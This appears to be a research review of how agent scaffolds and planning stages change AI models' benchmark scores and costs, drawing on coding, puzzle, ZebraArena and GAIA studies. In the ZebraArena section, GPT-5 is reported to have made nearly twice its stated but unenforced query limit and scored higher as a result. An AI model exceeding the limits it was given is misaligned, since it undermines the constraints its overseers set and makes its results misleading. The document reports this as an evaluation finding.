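*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared scaffolds from Anthropic and OpenAI with deepagents, which accepts models from any provider. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted 80 private coding tasks twice. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. The 95% intervals, −10.0 to +7.5 and −4.4 to +6.9, both include zero, so the experiment did not find an average advantage for the provider's own scaffold, but it could easily have missed one of 5 points.

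The Claude result combines two opposite ones. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from real code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, these nearly cancel:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2

Shuffling the two task labels produced a contrast this strong only 0.3% of the time. However, Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and other splits were possible. GPT-5.5 showed no similar contrast, since it solved every contest problem in both scaffolds. The opposite effects are a good reason to run a new experiment, but they don't yet show that Anthropic's scaffold suits contest problems.

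In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), two models attempted 50 terminal tasks once in each of three scaffolds. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the other two. The 95% interval for MiniMax's 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one.

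METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, reached a similar result in a February 2026 note. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Some readers suspected that METR's own scaffolds were lowering models' scores. METR therefore compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a simple ReAct loop. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions and has the model rate them before each step. It then recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

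METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas its tests run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though no user was present. METR's preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. If that holds, METR compared each product with the generic scaffold that suited its model better, and the note contains slight evidence of a crossover as well as its evidence against a large advantage for the products.

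The HarnessTax study, from Berkeley and the evaluation company Arena, tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex and PI on 60 tasks, with three repeats per task. It found that the scaffold changed pass rates by only a few points (Dickson, 2026, *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*).

### Cost differs more than score

Scaffolds with similar scores can have very different costs. On the 45 hardest tasks in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, GLM-5.3-Flash passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Yet it cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

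Part of the cost comes from the instructions and tool descriptions that a scaffold sends with every call, which take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But the scaffold with the shortest instructions is not always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because every step resends a growing history, it used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent than in either of the other two. Higher spending doesn't reliably lead to a better score, either. On Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-6 Astra cost $19.94 per task in DeepSeek Harness, more than four times its cost in PI, and solved five fewer tasks.

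Vats and Golev report the largest difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That figure needs some caution because Goose's total with Qwen works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that normally resends its instructions and history. Vats and Golev say different ways of counting tokens may be a factor.

Counting errors of this kind do happen. An earlier version of Arjmandi's paper counted deepagents' cached tokens twice and put its cost per solved task at 2.6 times that of Anthropic's scaffold and 1.8 times that of OpenAI's. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Anthropic's scaffold and 1.2 for OpenAI's. The corrected comparison with Anthropic's scaffold is still uncertain because 58 runs have no usage records. The true ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which scaffold incurred the missing cost.

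Time limits can also hide a difference between scaffolds with similar scores. In Arjmandi's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs with deepagents and in one run with Anthropic's scaffold. Eleven of those 32 runs had already produced a correct fix, and the benchmark counted them as solved.

### When the connection to the benchmark is at fault

An adapter is the code that passes each task from a benchmark to a scaffold and collects the answer. A poor adapter can create a large difference that comes from neither chance nor the scaffold's design. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Claw-SWE-Bench* by running GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, on 350 software bugs.

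With a minimal adapter, the model had to write its fix as a patch, which lists each changed line in a strict format. One wrong line number can make a patch unusable, and the benchmark could not apply 69.1% of the patches. The agent solved 19.3% of the tasks. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the test software generated the patch. Fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply, and the agent solved 71.2% of the tasks. These figures are averages of three runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites 19.1% and 73.4% for the same comparison.

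The 52-point gap mostly measures whether GLM can write a patch by hand, which OpenClaw users wouldn't ask it to do. Reruns don't remove this kind of error, because a bad adapter lowers the score every time. Finding it requires reading the failed runs. METR did this where Claude Code or Codex had fallen far behind, and found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs before comparing the scaffolds.

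### Testing the 38-point shift

Even without a rerun, it is possible to compare the 38.1-point shift between Claude and GPT, from OpenHands to PI, with chance. The four scores are 36, 19, 31 and 38 solved tasks out of 63. If *p* is the share solved, the variance of each score is *p*(1 − *p*)/63. If the four scores are independent, the standard error of the shift is the square root of the sum of the variances:

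√[(0.245 + 0.211 + 0.250 + 0.239) / 63] ≈ 0.122, or 12.2 points

The shift is therefore 3.1 standard errors from zero. For a comparison chosen in advance, chance would produce a shift this large in either direction about once in 500 experiments.

Nobody chose this comparison in advance, though. It is the largest of 60 such shifts on Terminal-Bench alone, because five models form 10 pairs and four scaffolds form 6. Multiplying the probability by 60, a standard but strict correction, raises it to about 11%. Counting the shifts on all three benchmarks raises it to about 34%.

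Assuming independence probably makes the evidence look weaker than it is. All four configurations attempted the same tasks, and all four tend to pass the easy ones. If every pair of scores had the same correlation *r* across tasks, the standard error would shrink to 12.2 × √(1 − *r*). With an assumed correlation of 0.4, it would be 9.5 points, and the probability after correcting for 60 comparisons would be below 1%. Li and colleagues have published their trajectories, so anyone can calculate the actual figure.

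Rerunning the same 63 tasks could also change the shift, because a task may pass in one run and fail in another. A task that passes with probability *p* flips between two runs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice its contribution to the variance in the number of tasks solved. A flip rate *f* on *n* tasks therefore implies a standard deviation of about √(*f*/(2*n*)) between reruns. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports a 13% flip rate, which would give a standard deviation of 3.2 points for each score and 6.4 for the shift. Doubling the flip rate would raise the latter to only 9.1. This estimate is rough because that paper used different tasks and models, but it suggests that a rerun would again favor GPT in PI by a wide margin.

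We can be less certain that other terminal tasks would show the same shift, and the true effect is probably smaller than 38 points, since the largest of many results tends to be partly luck. The other two benchmarks in the experiment show shifts of 11.4 and 7.5 points in the same direction. Again assuming independence, their standard errors are up to about 9 and 10 points, so neither would be convincing alone. We can't tell from any of these calculations whether the scaffold's design or some fault in the setup was the cause.

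### How small averages and large pairings can both be true

An average hides effects that point in opposite directions, as OpenCode's did. Zhang and colleagues found this too on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, with four runs per task. The two best scaffolds, PI and OpenCode, were only 1.3 points apart when averaged over four models. But OpenCode beat the DeepAgents scaffold by 18.0 points with MiniMax M3, while DeepAgents had the highest average with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

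A scaffold's effect can also be small on average because few of the tasks meet the condition it depends on. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested a scaffold that keeps only part of a long history in the model's context. It brought large gains when context was limited, but results on two well-known benchmarks were close when context was ample. High scores also limit how much results can differ. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of the larger task set with all three scaffolds, so no scaffold could have added much.

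The choice of scaffolds matters too. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are all established coding tools, while Zheng and colleagues tested seven more varied scaffolds, with three runs of all 350 tasks. Qwen 3.6-flash solved 62.8% of tasks in Hermes and 38.5% in GenericAgent, a gap of 24.3 points, compared with 10.2 points for each of the other two models. That is an interaction of about 14 points, but the models ranked in the same order in all seven scaffolds.

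The pairing effect was even larger in the ten-run experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues. Moving from nano-agent, a minimal scaffold, to R2E-Gym lowered Devstral-2's score from 63.5% to 34.9%, but raised the score of DeepSWE-preview, a model trained with R2E-Gym, from 31.4% to 34.4%. At temperature zero, Devstral-2 still lost 28 points, but DeepSWE-preview lost 1.2 points instead of gaining.

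## When does step-by-step interaction expose weak planning?

Step-by-step interaction exposes weak planning mainly when the scaffold accepts a bad move and the result doesn't show that the move was bad. When the scaffold reports each mistake clearly, the interaction can hide weak planning, because the model can repair a poor plan as it goes. A step-by-step scaffold can therefore help a model that uses feedback well and hurt one that picks each move without looking ahead.

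A plan written in one go has to be right throughout. If a model gets each step right with probability *q*, and its mistakes are independent, a plan of *n* steps is right with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. For 20 steps and *q* = 0.95, that is only 36%. If the scaffold instead rejects each wrong step and lets the model try again, the model will finish after an average of 20/0.95 ≈ 21 attempted steps. This advantage depends on the scaffold rejecting wrong steps, because if it carries them out, the model has to notice the mistake and recover from it.

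Models differ widely in how much worse they do at writing a complete plan than at choosing the next actions. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested 12 models on two kinds of task: writing a complete plan with all its tool calls, and choosing the next one to three actions from a record of earlier actions and results. GPT-4o was right on 19.5% of the complete plans and 57.6% of the next actions, while GPT-5 was right on 74.5% and 77.4%. The two sets contained different tasks, but complete plans were also harder when the researchers used the same 300 cases for both.

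The second test grades only the next few actions, so GPT-4o's 57.6% doesn't mean it would finish that share of tasks if it worked step by step. Every model did worse at predicting three actions than at predicting one. Sun and colleagues conclude that current models are better at reacting to the latest result than at keeping several future actions consistent.

### One puzzle, planned at once and move by move

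The 8-puzzle is a 3-by-3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. A move slides a neighboring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the tiles in order with the gap at the bottom right. Schepanowski and Ling, in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (November 2025), describe a run in which GPT-5-mini wrote a plan of 16 moves. The first 13 were legal and led to this board:

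```
1 2 3
4 5 _
6 7 8
```

The next move in the plan was tile 6, which wasn't beside the gap. The one-shot plan therefore failed, even though five tiles were already in place. The researchers then told GPT-5-mini which move was illegal and let it continue from this board. Its second plan contained six legal moves before another illegal one, and its third solved the puzzle in seven moves.

Choosing single moves from the same board is difficult for a different reason. A common measure of progress, the Manhattan distance, adds up how many squares each tile is from its goal. Here it is 5, with 3 for tile 6 and 1 each for tiles 7 and 8. Only tiles 3, 5 and 8 can move, and each of those moves raises the distance to 6. If the model moves tile 8 up, the only move that lowers the distance again is moving it back. A model that always takes the move that looks best by this measure will go back and forth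 between these two boards.

GPT-5-mini's own route from this board raised the distance to 8 before reaching 0 on the thirteenth move. Solving the puzzle therefore means making several moves that look like steps backward. A rule against undoing the last move prevents only the shortest loop. A model can still push three tiles around the same 2-by-2 corner, which restores the original board after 12 moves.

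### Errors that the scaffold reports

Schepanowski and Ling gave 50 random puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, without code or other tools. The first of three prompts contained only the rules, the second added three worked examples, and the third showed the same examples solved by a search guided by the Manhattan distance. On the first attempt, GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles with the rules alone, 22% with the worked examples and 30% with the search prompt. GPT-5-mini also solved about 8% with the rules alone, but it solved fewer with the longer prompts. Gemini solved one puzzle, with the rules alone, and Llama solved none.

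The models then got up to three more attempts at each puzzle they had failed, starting from the last valid board. One version of this test gave the model no feedback on its earlier attempt, a second described what had gone wrong, and a third also gave the length of the shortest remaining solution.

The most detailed feedback raised GPT-5-Thinking to 68% with the search prompt. With the worked examples, however, both GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-mini solved fewer puzzles as the feedback became more detailed. No version of the feedback could push a score below its first-attempt level, because only failed puzzles got another attempt. GPT-5-mini and Gemini both peaked at 18%, which they reached even with no comment, so most of their gain seems to come from saved progress and extra attempts. Llama still solved no puzzles.

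The repairs were also inefficient. The puzzles that GPT-5-Thinking solved in its best condition took an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves each, when 21 moves would have been enough.

If a scaffold reports errors reliably, the model may not need to see every result. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, May 2026) compared two ways of answering questions from databases and Wikipedia. In one, the model chose each tool call after seeing the previous result. In the other, it wrote all the calls in advance, and the scaffold prompted it for a new plan only if a call failed. Across four models, with three runs of each configuration, the second method was about as accurate as the first and used a third to half as many tokens.

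Those questions have a clear logical structure, and Otani and colleagues note that working step by step may still be better for exploratory tasks. Their scaffold also triggers a new plan only when a call returns no valid result, so a wrong fact in a valid form would go unnoticed until the end.

### Legal moves with no measure of progress

Schepanowski and Ling's last experiment removed the problem of illegal moves. At each turn, the model saw the current board, a list of the legal moves and its previous move, and had to reply with a single number. It could make up to 50 moves, although no 8-puzzle needs more than 31. None of the four models solved any of the 50 puzzles.

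GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini in 92% of runs and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini looped less often, but in 68% of runs it kept making legal moves until it reached the limit. On average, it made nearly 47 moves to reduce the Manhattan distance by about 6.

This is evidence of weak planning, but the scaffold contributed to the loops. A repeated board ended the run, yet the model had no record of earlier boards apart from its last move. A very strong planner wouldn't need that record, because it could work out a shortest solution at every turn and take the first step. The result shows that these models weren't doing that, but not how often they would have looped with a record of earlier boards.

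It is also unclear whether choosing single moves made any model worse. The prompt resembled the rules-only version, on which GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-mini had each solved about four puzzles. If four puzzles go from solved to unsolved and none go the other way, the coin-toss calculation for paired tasks gives a probability of 2 × (1/2)<sup>4</sup> = 12.5%, so the drop could be chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that a list of legal moves was not enough for the models to succeed.

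In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (March 2026), Göbel, Lorang and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 problems from Blocksworld, a classic planning task in which the planner moves one block at a time to turn a starting arrangement into a goal arrangement. They built a simulator, PyPDDLEngine, that lets a model carry out one action, see the new state, list the legal actions, review its history or reset the problem.

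They compared this with a method in which Haiku wrote a complete plan. If the plan was invalid, Haiku started again with no information about the failure. A classical search program, Fast Downward, provided a third comparison. All three had 180 seconds per problem:

| Method | Problems solved | Ran out of time | Gave up early | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, complete plans | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 | 44,705 |
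| Haiku, one action at a time | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 | none |

The step-by-step method's three extra solutions could easily be due to chance. Complete plans solved at least four problems that the step-by-step method did not, so the step-by-step method must have solved at least seven that complete plans did not. Even with a split of 7 to 4, two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 55% of the time. Göbel and colleagues ran each problem only once.

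When Haiku worked step by step, it stopped on six problems because it judged them unsolvable, but complete plans solved four of them. On a group of ten hard problems, step-by-step work solved two and complete plans solved five. However, step-by-step work also found a valid 186-action plan for a problem that neither complete plans nor Fast Downward solved.

Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the simulator's feedback. The simulator reports whether an action was legal, what the new state is and whether the model has reached the goal, but not whether it is getting closer. A coding agent often has better information, because a failing test can show what is wrong with the code. This explanation fits the early exits, but Göbel and colleagues did not test it by adding a measure of progress.

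The time limit may also be part of the explanation. The 186-action plan took between 108 and 136 seconds, and at that pace Haiku could carry out roughly 250 to 310 actions within the 180-second limit. In the group of ten hard problems, Fast Downward's plans averaged 328 actions even after it spent time shortening them. Haiku's plans were usually shorter than that, but the limit could still have ended some runs that were going well.

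Göbel and colleagues suspect that Haiku was also recalling memorized solutions to a well-known kind of problem. Its plans were often shorter than Fast Downward's and were about the same length with and without step-by-step feedback. If Haiku was relying on memory, a high score with either method wouldn't prove good planning.

### Wasted queries and early stopping

In the block and tile puzzles, the model can see the whole problem from the start. When it has to gather information first, it can also fail by asking useless questions or answering too soon. In *ZebraArena* (March 2026), Zhao, Schmidt and colleagues tested seven models on logic puzzles in which each house has one owner, one color, one pet and so on. They removed some clues, so the model had to recover the missing information with tool calls. A fact query checks whether a house has a certain attribute, and a relation query checks,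 for example, whether one person lives next to another. Both return yes or no.

This table shows the results for 173 medium-sized puzzles with four missing clues. A call is useful if it rules out at least one remaining solution. The last column is the share of puzzles on which the model made fewer than four valid calls.

| Model | Accuracy | Calls | Valid calls | Useful calls | Too few calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
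| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 14.9 | 14.8 | 7.4 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.8% | 8.4 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7% | 8.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 65.9% | 15.8 | 15.0 | 6.3 | 12.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 7.2 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.4% | 5.7 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.6% | 8.0 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 7.5% |

The number of calls is a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5 wasted half of its calls and still solved every puzzle, while GPT-5-mini did nearly as well with far fewer. GPT-OSS often answered before it had enough information. Llama seldom made too few calls, but many of its calls were useless, and it solved very few puzzles. GPT-5's score on hard puzzles is 60% in the abstract, but the detailed results show between 93% and 100% on the largest ones.

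Which model did better depended on the type of query. When only fact queries were available, Qwen solved 81.5% of these puzzles and GPT-OSS 40.5%. With only relation queries, Qwen fell to 35.8% and GPT-OSS rose to 45.1%. GPT-OSS's gain is small enough to be chance, but Qwen's drop is not. The two models also swapped ranks on puzzles with three missing clues. About a fifth of Qwen's relation calls were invalid, compared with almost none of its fact calls. A team that saw only the relation results could have mistaken part of this formatting problem for poor planning.

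Zhao and colleagues also told the models how many queries they could make, but did not enforce the limit. With a limit of four, Gemini-2.5-Pro made 3.4 calls and its accuracy fell from 65.9% to 12.1%. GPT-5 made 7.5 calls, almost twice its limit, and scored 97.7%. Models can therefore score higher in this comparison by ignoring the limit. The results also suggest that four queries are too few in practice, although the benchmark treats four as the theoretical minimum. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each made at least seven useful calls under every limit.

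Higher limits had mixed effects. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 67.6% with a limit of 12, slightly above its score with no stated limit. GPT-OSS scored 19.7% with a limit of 11, well below its original 32.4%, and averaged only 3.8 calls. Some models evidently make too few calls when a prompt mentions a budget, even a large one.

Whether a model stops early also depends on the task. GPT-5 almost never asked too few questions in ZebraArena, but *AgentEscapeBench* (May 2026) found a different pattern in longer puzzles with chains of dependent tool calls. At the hardest level, GPT-5 made the fewest calls of any model, 120.4 on average, and solved only 20% of the puzzles. The researchers attribute the low count to giving up early, so making few calls is a sign of efficiency only if the model also succeeds.

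### Settling on the first good answer

A model can use its whole budget and still explore badly. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Failing to Explore* (January 2026), tested this with three search tasks that contain attractive but poor solutions:

- In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and seven low ones.
- In TreeSearch, it explores a tree in which some branches start well but improve little, while others start badly and end well.
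- In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 true-or-false variables and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition on four variables.

For each task, the researchers wrote a simple program that explored first and then concentrated on promising areas. They also tried splitting a budget of 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 and keeping the best result. The scores below are shares of the best possible result, averaged over at least 40 runs. The first number in each cell is for a single run and the second is for four short ones.

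| | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 0.48 → 0.96 | 0.68 → 0.95 | 0.54 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| Simple program, single run | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Splitting the budget cannot help an ideal player, because one long run could include every query from the four short runs, and its best result would be at least as good. The gains therefore show that the models were using their queries poorly. However, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.91 to 0.84 on TreeSearch with three runs, and GPT-5's fell slightly on MaxSatSearch.

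The trajectories of failed runs show how this happens. In HillSearch, Qwen2.5-7B explored for six queries and spent the other 42 near low peaks. In TreeSearch, it followed a branch to the end even when the rewards were poor. In MaxSatSearch, it changed only a few variables at a time. Random guessing would have been more likely to satisfy the repeated condition, which is worth two thirds of the score. A random guess satisfies it one time in 16, so the chance that at least one of 48 guesses would satisfy it is 1 − (15/16)<sup>48</sup>, or about 95%.

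Larger query budgets didn't reliably help. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on HillSearch with 36 queries but 0.72 with 48. Replacing the history with a summary six times per run raised Qwen2.5-7B's HillSearch score from 0.33 to 0.62, but no other model was tested this way. The summaries shortened the context, but they also listed the unexplored parts of the curve and included a question about whether the model was stuck, so it is unclear whether the model had trouble with a long history or with deciding where to look.

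### When is a low score evidence of poor planning?

Weak planning is only one explanation for a low interactive score. The model may instead have lost track of the state, sent malformed tool calls, had too small a budget or never received an error message. Researchers can test each of these alternatives by changing only that part of the scaffold and rerunning the same tasks.

A scaffold can test for lost state by showing the model the full current state and the states it has already visited at every step. If the score recovers, the model could plan but couldn't keep track. Illegal moves are also a clue to lost state. They ended most of Gemini's and Llama's first attempts at the 8-puzzle, so those attempts are weak evidence of how well either model plans. The single-move experiment supplied the current board but not the earlier ones. Continued looping would be much stronger evidence of a planning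 deficit if the models also saw the earlier boards and could reason in writing before each move.

Malformed calls are easier to identify, because a log records how many calls the scaffold rejected. Researchers can test their effect by repairing the format automatically, or by offering an equivalent tool that the model handles well, and seeing whether the score rises. In the ZebraArena table, nearly all of Gemini-2.5-Pro's calls were valid, so formatting can't explain why it missed a third of the puzzles. Formatting remains a possible cause for Qwen with relation queries.

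To test whether a budget is too small, researchers can raise it and check both the score and whether the model uses the extra steps. If the model uses them and improves, the old budget was too small. If it leaves them unused, as GPT-OSS did, it is stopping too early. If it uses them without improving, poor choice of actions becomes a more likely explanation. The type of limit (steps, tokens or time) also matters, since a slow model with a sound plan can still run out of time. The scaffold should enforce the limit, because otherwise a model can score better by exceeding it.

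When a model gets no error message, the remedy is a scaffold that reports every failure, including timeouts like the one that let Kimi K3 recover from its hung image edit. A model that repeats a call after a clear error has received feedback but failed to use it. Sun and colleagues replaced the result of an important tool with an error and offered a substitute tool. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 42.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tried the broken tool again in 24.3%.

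If the score stays low after all four changes, poor planning is the most likely explanation. The evidence is stronger if a simple program does well with the same information and budget, as in *Failing to Explore*. By this standard, that study has the best evidence of a planning deficit among the four, although the role of long histories is unsettled. The 8-puzzle result is suggestive, and the block-stacking result mainly shows that feedback on each action added little for one small model. ZebraArena is the most useful for telling the causes apart because it counts invalid, useless and missing queries separately. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026) asks for an explicit plan first, which is a different kind of change because it helps with planning itself.

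All the models in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier, and scores on interactive tests such as ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply during 2026, so the result of zero on the 8-puzzle may no longer hold for current models. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (October 2026) uses the same kind of puzzle, with 320 boards whose shortest solutions take 10 to 40 moves and 80 harder ones that take 50 or 60. But the models have to write the whole solution at once, so the test can't show whether newer models still go in circles when they choose one move at a time.

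## Does a separate planning stage help every model?

A separate planning stage helps some models a lot, makes little difference to others, and in one case cut a model's score in half. It is meant to help models that choose their steps badly one at a time, by making them write a plan first. Some scaffolds add only this stage, while others also split the work into roles, with separate calls for planning, acting and reviewing.

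The most direct comparison comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Starace pre-registered it, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and a program checks the short answers. The comparison used the 53 questions of Level 1 and the 86 harder questions of Level 2, with three attempts at each question in three scaffolds:

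- The baseline was an ordinary ReAct loop.
- In the plan-first scaffold, the model writes a detailed plan without any tools. A fresh prompt then gives it the plan and the tools.
- In the three-role scaffold, a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. The same model plays all three roles.

The five models had 6,255 planned runs, of which 5,907 finished. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with unfinished runs counted as wrong. The gap is the difference in percentage points between a model's best and worst scaffolds.

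| Level | Model | ReAct | Plan-first | Three-role | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 22.6 | 45.9 | 23.3 |
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 6.9 |
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 12.6 |
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 5.7 |
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 22.5 | 42.6 | 20.2 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 9.7 |
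| 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 65.5 | 69.8 | 14.0 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 86.0 | 75.2 | 16.7 |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 77.9 | 5.8 |

The fairest comparison is between the two planning scaffolds, because they offer the same tools. At Level 2, moving from the three-role scaffold to the plan-first one lowered Haiku's score by 20.2 points (95% interval −28.7 to −11.6) and raised Gemini's by 10.9 (+3.5 to +18.6). Both intervals exclude zero, so the change had opposite effects on the two models. Gemini also moved from behind GPT-5.5 to ahead of it, but both gaps were small.

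Haiku made 4.4 tool calls per Level 2 question in the plan-first scaffold, compared with 29.9 in ReAct. GPT-5.5 made a similar number, 4.8, and answered 82% correctly. Haiku may have been following poor plans or answering too early. The three-role scaffold could have caught some of those errors, because its rater can send an answer back, but the experiment did not test this.

### Where the 28-point gap comes from

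Starace reports the largest gap as 28 points, for Opus at Level 2, but the table shows 14 there. The difference comes from a software fault. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that its published software library could not read. The fault spoiled 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. At Level 2, it ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs in the three-role scaffold and 53 in the plan-first one.

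Counting the 43 runs as wrong gives Opus 180/258 = 69.8% in the three-role scaffold. Leaving them out gives 180/215 = 83.7%, which is 27.9 points above ReAct. The higher figure is right only if those 43 runs would have succeeded as often as the others. That is doubtful, because the fault occurred after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the context. This happens in long runs, which tend to involve hard questions. Even if all 43 had succeeded, the lead over ReAct would have been 30.6 points, so 27.9 points is near the top of the possible range. None of Opus's first attempts had the fault, so comparing only those would give a cleaner estimate.

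The Level 1 results also depend on how the lost runs are counted. ReAct is Opus's best scaffold by 6.9 points if they count as wrong, but all three scaffolds are within 2.9 points of each other if they are left out.

The ReAct baseline also had different tools. It had a web browser but no text editor, while the planning scaffolds had a text editor and a search tool that used each provider's own search service. Any comparison with ReAct therefore reflects differences in tools as well as planning.

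This weakens the study's finding about model families. At Level 2, the three-role scaffold beat ReAct by 11.2 points with Haiku, 9.7 with Sonnet and 14.0 with Opus, but by only 5.8 with Gemini and 1.6 with GPT-5.5. Without the faulted runs, its leads with the three Claude models grow to between 19 and 28 points. Starace concludes that the advantage depends on a model's family rather than its strength. But a difference between Anthropic's search service and the others could produce the same pattern, and the study tested only one model each from Google and OpenAI, too few to represent either family. The plan-first scaffold also doesn't follow the pattern, since it beat ReAct by 16.7 points with Gemini and trailed it by 8.9 with Haiku.

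Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode, which the original plan had left on, because its cost was unpredictable. A model that reasons at length before it acts may already do much of the work of a planning stage, so the gains from adding one could be smaller in normal use.

### Two predictions that failed

Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. The test was a regression that predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from the question, the level, the scaffold and the model. Adding a separate term for each pairing of model and scaffold, which takes (5 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 8 extra terms, improved the fit far more than chance would (*p* < 0.0001). Scaffold effects therefore did differ between models, but not in the predicted order. These are the gaps for the three Claude models, from weakest to strongest:

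| | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, faulted runs left out | 25.0 | 13.4 | 2.9 |
| Level 2, faulted runs left out | 26.2 | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| Level 1, faulted runs counted as wrong | 23.3 | 6.9 | 12.6 |
| Level 2, faulted runs counted as wrong | 20.2 | 9.7 | 14.0 |

Only the first row fits the prediction. Excluding the faulted runs, Opus scored about 80% or more in every scaffold at Level 1, so its scores had less room to vary. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in ReAct at Level 2, had the smallest gap at that level, and that gap may be due to chance. Its 95% interval excludes zero, but this is weak evidence because the gap is the best score minus the worst, which can never be negative. None of the direct comparisons between two scaffolds shows a clear difference for GPT-5.5.

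The other failed prediction was that the plan-first scaffold would help most on questions with attached documents, where the order of operations matters. Starace compared the scaffold's lead over ReAct on those questions with its lead on the rest. Of the ten combinations of model and level, one supported the prediction, four contradicted it and five were inconclusive. Excluding the faulted runs removed the one supporting result, which was for Opus at Level 1.

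The evidence against the prediction is also weak, because only 16 questions had documents. With ReAct, Gemini was correct on all 30 attempts at the Level 2 document questions, so it could not improve on them. With the plan-first scaffold, it was correct on one fewer of those 30 attempts and on 44 more of the other 228. This counts against the prediction mainly because planning helped so much on the other questions.

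Planning did save effort. The five models averaged 22.0 tool calls per Level 2 question in ReAct, 8.8 in the three-role scaffold and 6.4 in the plan-first one. Gemini's cost per correct answer at Level 2 fell from $0.49 in ReAct to $0.23 in the plan-first scaffold. Gemini with the plan-first scaffold was both the cheapest and the most accurate of the 15 configurations at that level.

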